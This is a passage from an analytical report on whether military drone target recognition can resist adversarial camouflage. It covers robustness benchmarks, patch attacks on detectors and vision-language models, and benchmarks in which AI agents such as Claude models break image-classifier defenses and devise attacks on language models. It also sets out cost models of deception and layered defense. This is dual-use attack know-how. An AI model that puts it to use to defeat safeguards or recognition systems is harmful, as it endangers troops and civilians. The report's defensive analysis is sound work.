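| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 8/255 | 44.8 | 75.1 | 96.1 |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | 4/255 | 62.1 | 78.8 | 91.0 |

The robust accuracies are upper limits, because *RobustBench* tests every model with the same set of attacks, AutoAttack. Its organisers invite others to check the results with adaptive attacks. The tests also cover only faint changes to whole images, so a high score wouldn't show that a model resists attacks that use paint.

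In July 2026, the newest model in the ranking dated from 2024, possibly because researchers have turned to other problems. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the field has shifted to large language models, after slow progress even on "toy" problems like this one.

More computing power alone seems unlikely to solve the problem. Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks of eight sizes on computer-generated datasets of varying size and quality, then fitted a formula to the results. The formula predicts that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 will level off near 90%, roughly their estimate of human performance, because some altered images no longer fit their labels. Reaching that level with 2024 methods would take about 10<sup>30</sup> arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips of the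 time. Training their best model took over 10<sup>21</sup> operations. A forecast that extends a billionfold beyond the data could easily be wrong by a large factor, and better training methods would change it. But the estimate would have to be far too high for an army to be able to afford this approach.

Zimmerli and colleagues instead tested 36 existing models on images altered with noise, overlaid patterns, pasted objects and changes of style. None of these attacks was computed against a particular model. Models trained on ten times as many images had an attack success rate about 3 percentage points lower, and models ten times larger had a rate about 13 points lower. If the trend for data held, reducing the average success rate to 10% through data alone would take about 250 trillion images. One model, DINOv2-G, had already reached 10.3% with a carefully selected dataset less than a hundredth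 the size of the largest. An army with few pictures of enemy vehicles might therefore gain more from choosing its training images well than from collecting as many as it can.

### Are vision-language models sturdier?

A vision-language model takes a picture and a written request, such as "locate the person", and can answer with the coordinates of a box. The geometric evidence gives little reason to hope that these models are harder to fool than a typical detector, even though they learn from a much wider range of images. Salvatore and colleagues also measured CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions. The images that it matched strongly to "a photo of a bedroom" varied in more than 135,000 of 150,528 possible directions, and so did those that it matched to a string of random letters.

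In *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness in the Edge VLM Era*, Liang, Luo and Yuan (2026) directly compared six detectors with five vision-language models small enough to run on a device. They computed a separate white-box patch for each model and placed it over the middle of a person. To exclude the effect of covering part of the person, they counted only images in which the model could still find the person behind a plain grey patch of the same size. The table shows all five vision-language models and the most and least vulnerable detectors.

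| Model | Type | Attack success rate (%) | Images with no box at all (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO11s | Detector | 78.3 | 72.8 |
| YOLO-World | Detector | 18.2 | 15.6 |
| InternVL3-2B | Vision-language | 57.7 | 56.7 |
| PaliGemma 2-3B | Vision-language | 55.2 | 53.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | Vision-language | 20.1 | 0.0 |
| LFM2.5-VL-3B | Vision-language | 14.3 | 0.0 |
| MiniCPM-V 4.6 | Vision-language | 9.2 | 0.7 |

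The two ranges overlap so much that replacing a detector with a vision-language model would not in itself make a drone harder to fool. The low scores may also understate how vulnerable some models are. The attack tried to stop each model from starting a box. InternVL3 and PaliGemma start one with a special marker, which the attack could suppress. The other three have no such marker and write coordinates as ordinary text, so the attack may have suited them badly. An adaptive attacker would try to move the box instead. Changing the request from "locate the person" to "identify the person", with the same patch, raised the success rate against MiniCPM-V from 9% to 43%, so a defender shouldn't rely on the lower figure.

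Liang and colleagues argue that a missing box is less dangerous than a misplaced one because the rest of the system can detect that the model returned nothing. That is true in their test, where every image contains exactly one person. But a drone searching for trucks records mostly empty fields, and the software returns the same result for a hidden truck as for an empty field. A misplaced box might at least make an operator look at the image, though it could also send a weapon to the wrong place.

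The researchers applied all the patches digitally. They did not test larger vision-language models, which might do better but would need a data link or a bigger computer on board.

### AI agents that break defenses

In 2020, *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated", because each one needs tuning to its target. AI agents can now do part of this work, and Carlini and colleagues built *AutoAdvExBench* to measure how much. An agent receives a paper describing a defense and its code, and must work without human help to produce images that fool the defense. The test includes 51 working versions of defenses from research papers and 24 tidier versions from Google's self-study course.

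| Agent | Course exercises broken | Research defenses broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Best single agent on research code, March 2025 | 54% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Best combination of agents | 87% | 37% |

The last two rows come from the later version of *AutoAdvExBench*, presented at ICML 2025. They appear to be the latest published scores, but they predate the current generation of models, so agents can probably break many more of these defenses today. Some of the defenses had published breaks that the models might have seen in training. But giving agents the published attack did not significantly raise their scores in the March test, so memory probably didn't help much. A human expert might still break the 63% of defenses that survived.

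Agents have since begun to invent attacks as well as apply them. In *Claudini* (2026), they devised algorithms for attacking language models that outperformed more than 30 existing ones. *AutoDojo* (2026) describes an automated attacker that adapts to each defense of a language-model agent without seeing the model's internals. Across ten defenses, fixed tests often made a defense look better than it was. Nobody seems to have published a similar study of military target recognition, but image attacks suit this kind of search because they are easy to score automatically.

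With automation, an attacker no longer needs a rare specialist but still needs information about the defense, since the agents in *AutoAdvExBench* had the defense's full code. An enemy would have to capture a drone or build a good imitation of its software, then turn the computed pixels into paint that works outdoors.

Defenders always have their own code, so they may gain more at first. In the earlier example, eight models on four types of drone produced 32 versions to test. A small team of experts could not design a new attack for each version after every update, but a set of agents might. As with human red teams, a failed attack may mean only that the agent wasn't good enough, so the defender would have to repeat the tests whenever better agents appear, even if the detector has not changed.

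### The case for optimism

Military systems with narrow tasks may be easier to defend than most of this evidence suggests. Under the same limit on how much an attacker can change the input, the most robust classifier is right 75% of the time with ten classes and 45% with a hundred. A checkpoint camera that only has to tell trucks from cars has a narrow task. A drone's detector also has few classes, but it must tell a truck from everything else in the landscape, and the enemy can choose which part of the landscape to imitate.

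Physical limits also help the defender, since the APRICOT patches and Woo and Lee's car patches were both less effective once printed. The clothing study is the main reason not to rely on these limits.

Certificates provide a guarantee that better attack software can't invalidate, which none of the broken defenses had. So far, that guarantee covers only small patches on objects that fill much of the image.

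Benchmark scores have also improved steadily. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 47% for the best defense in the 2018 study to 75% in 2024, under nearly the same limit on changes to the images. If about 10% of the attacked images no longer fit their labels, no model could score above about 90%, so researchers have closed well over half of the gap since 2018. At the same pace, they would close the rest in about three years. But the scaling study predicts much slower progress, and the ranking has no entry newer than 2024 to show that the pace has continued.

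## Is it enough to make deception expensive?

A detector that an expert can still fool may be good enough if fooling it costs the enemy more than the enemy gains. Engineers already judge armor and encryption this way. Some weapon will get through any tank's armor, but the enemy has to bring it within range. A computer can break a cipher by trying every key, but each extra bit in the key doubles the work. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) gives AI security the same goal of raising the cost of an attack, ideally well beyond what the attacker would gain. DARPA's ARTE score fits this view because it counts an attack's time and cost.

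Supporters point out that deception takes a lot of work. The enemy must learn enough about the model to imitate it, then compute a pattern, fit it to vehicles of different shapes, and keep it working in dust and changing light. Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, put patches on a Jeep and filmed it from a drone for *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (2022). In computer tests, their white-box patches cut the detection rates of three models to nearly zero. Outdoors, the patches stopped working once the drone was above about 100 feet (30 metres), because the camera could no longer resolve the pattern. Woo and Lee's patches still had some effect at 60 metres, so the limit evidently varies with the patch, camera and detector.

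### What the enemy pays and gains

Let *p* be the chance that a pattern saves a truck that a drone would otherwise destroy, and *V* the value of the truck and its load. Developing the pattern costs *D* once, however many trucks (*n*) wear it. Each truck also costs *c* to paint and maintain. Finally, *e* is the cost of exposure, meaning the extra losses to expect because the pattern gives the truck away to people or other sensors. Deception pays when

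$$pV > \frac{D}{n} + c + e$$

All the numbers in this example are invented. The truck and its load are worth $100,000, and the pattern has a 10% chance of saving them.

| Per truck | One truck | A thousand trucks |
|---|---|---|
| Development | $500,000 | $500 |
| Paint and upkeep | $500 | $500 |
| Exposure | $1,500 | $1,500 |
| Total cost | $502,000 | $2,500 |
| Expected value saved | $10,000 | $10,000 |

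The pattern is far too expensive to be worthwhile for one truck, but it is worthwhile for any fleet of 63 or more. To make it not worthwhile for a thousand trucks, the defender would have to make development 16 times as expensive or cut the chance of success from 10% to below 2.5%.

Development costs matter even less once the pattern exists, because the enemy has already paid them. Samsinger, Merkle and colleagues (2021), in *When Should You Defend Your Classifier?*, show that a further attack is then worthwhile if

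$$\text{success rate} > \frac{O + F}{R + F}$$

where *O* is the cost of each attack, *F* the penalty for failure and *R* the reward for success. With the numbers above, the threshold is about 2%. The researchers expect it to be close to zero in practice, since most attackers risk little by failing.

A truck crew may risk much more, and the defender can increase that risk. *The Promises and Perils of Adversarial Camouflage*, from IQT, an investment firm that serves US intelligence agencies, reports that patches which fool detectors in overhead images are easy to uncover. Newdick suggests that drones could be trained to target striped trucks, because nothing else on the battlefield looks like them. If that raised the penalty for a failed pattern from $1,500 to $10,000, the enemy's threshold would rise to about 10%.

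### Why a high price may not be enough

The main objection, shown in the table, is that one successful design can protect a whole fleet. The design doesn't have to work often. Russia's Shahed drones hit their targets less than 10% of the time, according to CSIS's *Calculating the Cost-Effectiveness of Russia's Drone Strikes*, but they are cheap enough for Russia to launch salvos almost daily. Paint is also cheap, so it could be worthwhile even if it rarely works.

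Keeping the model secret may add less to the enemy's work than its supporters hope. Zhang and colleagues tested this on a simple classifier of small everyday photographs that was 73% accurate on clean images. Accuracy fell to 8% when the attacker had the model. It fell to 18% when the attacker had neither the model's design nor its training data, and had to collect data and train a substitute.

An enemy may also get the model from captured equipment. The Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Force Generation and Technological Adaptations Update, July 25, 2025* (2025) describes an analysis that Ukraine's military intelligence published of the parts inside a Russian drone. Identifying parts is much easier than extracting a neural network, and the analysis doesn't show that anyone extracted one. But *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (2026) notes that researchers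 have attacked neural networks through their hardware with fairly accessible equipment, whereas protecting against such attacks may require redesigned chips.

When a defender blocks one kind of deception, the enemy can switch to the easiest one that still works. A detector that resists every computed pattern is of limited use if a tarpaulin hides the truck just as well. *Robustness, Cost, and Attack-Surface Concentration in Phishing Detection* (2026) found that models of different designs were equally easy to evade as long as the same easy changes to a web page still worked. Making the model more accurate did not increase the effort an attacker typically needed. Zhang and colleagues found something similar in software that identifies speakers. A sophisticated computed attack lowered its accuracy from 82% to 70%, while simply degrading the recording lowered it to 32%.

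Finally, a target may be worth more to the enemy than what it cost to buy. *Make the Adversary Spend More* (2026), a paper on computer decoys, warns that a cost that is excessive for one asset may be too low for another that the attacker values more. If a $100,000 truck carries the only ammunition for tomorrow's attack, the enemy will accept a very expensive disguise for it.

### What deception costs the defender

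The side that falls for a decoy wastes a weapon. Ukrainska Pravda quotes prices of $1 million to $6.5 million for a Kalibr cruise missile. Russia fired ten or more of them at wooden HIMARS launchers in 2022, which cost it at least $10 million and possibly more than $65 million. Kyiv Post reports an August 2024 claim by a Czech blogger that a $3 million Iskander-M missile had hit an inflatable rocket launcher. Decoys can also be supplied without an arms industry. Euromaidan Press (2024) describes a volunteer team that sent Ukrainian units some 200 dummies of one anti-tank missile system.

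Suppose one launcher in five is real, as in the earlier example, and a Kalibr always destroys what it hits. Firing at all of them costs $5 million to $32.5 million for each real launcher destroyed. If the army fires only after a favourable thermal reading, which raises the chance that a launcher is real to 69%, the cost falls to between $1.4 million and $9.4 million. The savings can quickly cover the price of an expensive sensor, although one real launcher in ten escapes.

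Reacting to deception can make a defender more likely to hit the wrong people, which is worse than wasting a missile. Suppose developers lower a detector's confidence threshold to catch painted trucks, and the share of civilian lorries it labels as military rises from 1 in 1,000 to 5 in 1,000. On a road with 2,000 civilian lorries a day, false labels would rise from two to ten a day. A rule that treats any striped vehicle as hostile would also endanger civilians driving striped lorries and friendly troops driving captured striped vehicles.

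The enemy's side of the inequality does not include these harms, except perhaps as a gain. Making deception not worthwhile most of the time does not reduce the harm when the enemy tries it anyway.

### Several layers, one attack

Layered defense puts several obstacles in the enemy's way, such as a hardened detector, a second sensor and a person who checks the result. If each of three layers misses 20% of deceptions, it is tempting to multiply and conclude that only 0.8% get through all three. The correct calculation is

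$$P(\text{all miss}) = P(A)\,P(B \mid A)\,P(C \mid A, B)$$

where *P*(*B* | *A*) is the chance that the second layer misses a deception that the first has already missed. If that chance is 70%, and the third layer misses 80% of what gets past both, the total is 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.8, or 11.2%. That is 14 times the first estimate, although the first layer is as good as before. Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, give the same warning about multiplying separately measured rates for finding a fault and repairing it.

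Layers can fail together even without an enemy. In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian pushing a bicycle across a road in Arizona at night. The car had a camera, radar and LiDAR, but Zhang and colleagues report that two of the three failed to recognise her correctly. The software changed its label for her at least six times in the last 5.6 seconds, and each time it discarded the record of her movement.

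The RAND team's argument about video has a similar weakness. They calculate that a patch which works in 99% of frames would still reveal the vehicle once every 3.3 seconds, often enough to track it. That average is correct at 30 frames a second, but neighbouring frames look alike, so the patch's failures may cluster when the light or angle changes, and a drone could fly a whole pass without a single detection.

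An enemy who knows about the layers can design one attack against all of them, as with the correlated model failures described earlier. In *Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System* (2026), attacks on a three-level detector worked better the more levels the attacker knew. Files that passed the first two levels triggered the third, which was the slowest and most resource-intensive, so the attacks slowed the whole system. In a military system, the last and slowest level is often a person.

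Layers still help if they measure different things, but only attacks on the complete system can show how much.

### How much defense is worth buying?

Majumdar and Chavan treat security as a race in a mathematical game. The defender invests first, and the attacker then decides how hard to search for a weakness. Searching is not worthwhile when

$$m\mu \ge \frac{vr}{k}$$

Here *m* is the rate at which the defender finds weaknesses, and *μ* is the rate at which it repairs a weakness the attacker is already using. On the right, *v* is what a working attack gains per day, *r* is how quickly a unit of effort finds a weakness, and *k* is the cost of that effort. A defender who finds weaknesses twice as fast can therefore take twice as long to repair them. Doubling the attacker's costs halves the required product of *m* and *μ*.

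The model concerns language-model systems, but two of its results seem relevant here. Deterring every attack can cost more than the attacks themselves, so a sensible defender may choose not to deter them all. Better defense can also make the attacker search harder for a while, although the chance of a successful attack does not rise.

Other game-theoretic models reach different conclusions. In *The Adversarial Discount* (2026), more defense makes the attacker's own AI more valuable, because the AI has more defense to erode. In *Adversarial Machine Learning and Defense Game for NextG Signal Classification* (2022), which concerns radio signals, higher attack costs lead to fewer attacks and let the defender spend less. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification* (2016) recommends varying the detection threshold at random, presumably so that an attacker cannot aim just below it.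 These models assume the costs and rewards are known, but an army has to guess most of them.

Making attacks harder does not always stop them. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), language model developers have significantly increased the effort needed to get around their models' safeguards, yet human experts and attack algorithms still do so consistently.

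### Repainting against retraining

Cost imposition is much more effective if each pattern soon stops working. If the savings and exposure costs in the truck example build up evenly over six months, a painted truck gains about $330 a week. The pattern costs $1,000 per truck to develop and apply, so it pays for itself in just over three weeks. If AI agents cut the development cost from $500,000 to $50,000, it pays for itself in less than two weeks.

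Zhang and colleagues estimate that a defender needs days to weeks to develop a countermeasure, hours to distribute a software update and weeks to train personnel. The time needed to notice the deception varies most and depends partly on luck. The researchers also simulated placing metal reflectors on vehicles in radar images, which cut a detector's mean average precision from 57 to 32. Retraining restored it to 56, but the developers already knew what the reflectors looked like.

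Defense Daily's *Navy, DIU Tout Fast-Paced Retraining Of Automatic Target Recognition For UUVs* reports that the US Navy cut the time to update target recognition on its underwater drones from six months to a few days, and showed this in an exercise in the fall of 2023. Lockheed Martin's *How AI is Training Radars on Emerging Drone Threats and More* claims a similar improvement for the Navy's Aegis combat system, from months to days or even hours, though the company is describing its own product. Neither figure measures how well the updated software resists deception.

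In Euromaidan Press' *Russia paints military trucks with zebra stripes to confuse Ukrainian drone AI* (2026), a spokesperson for Brave1, Ukraine's state-backed defense technology platform, says that Russian forces are "continuously testing new camouflage" and that Ukrainian developers respond. Humphreys expects any one paint job to have a "brief shelf life", but says in UT Austin Radionavigation Lab's *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (2026) that retraining would take thousands of images of painted vehicles.

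The defender has an advantage because developers retrain a model once and copy it to every drone of the same type, while the enemy has to paint each truck separately. If 20 teams each paint one truck a day, painting a thousand trucks takes 50 days. A defender who photographs the first painted trucks and updates its drones within three weeks would face a fleet that is less than half painted. The enemy could respond by using several patterns at once, but would have to pay to develop each one.

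### Where raising costs may be enough

The answer depends on how many chances the defender gets and what a single failure costs.

| Mission | Chances to check | Cost of one failure | Is cost imposition enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watching a supply depot for weeks | Many | A late or wrong count | Often |
| Hunting trucks far from civilians with cheap drones | Some | A drone, or a truck that escapes | Often |
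| Firing a scarce missile at a launcher | Few | Millions of dollars | Only with a further check |
| Striking near civilians | Few | Civilian lives | No |
| Defending a ship against missiles | Almost none | The ship and its crew | No |

At the depot, a deception that works 80% of the time would work on all of ten independent looks only 11% of the time. Ten looks by the same model at the same paint are not independent, so the defender should vary the angle, sensor and time of day. An analyst can also wait for another image before reporting.

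The ship has no such margin. If its recognition software has an independent 99% chance of correctly identifying each incoming missile, it has only a 37% chance of identifying all of the first hundred. An enemy might spend a fortune on one missile that looks like something else, because the ship is worth far more.
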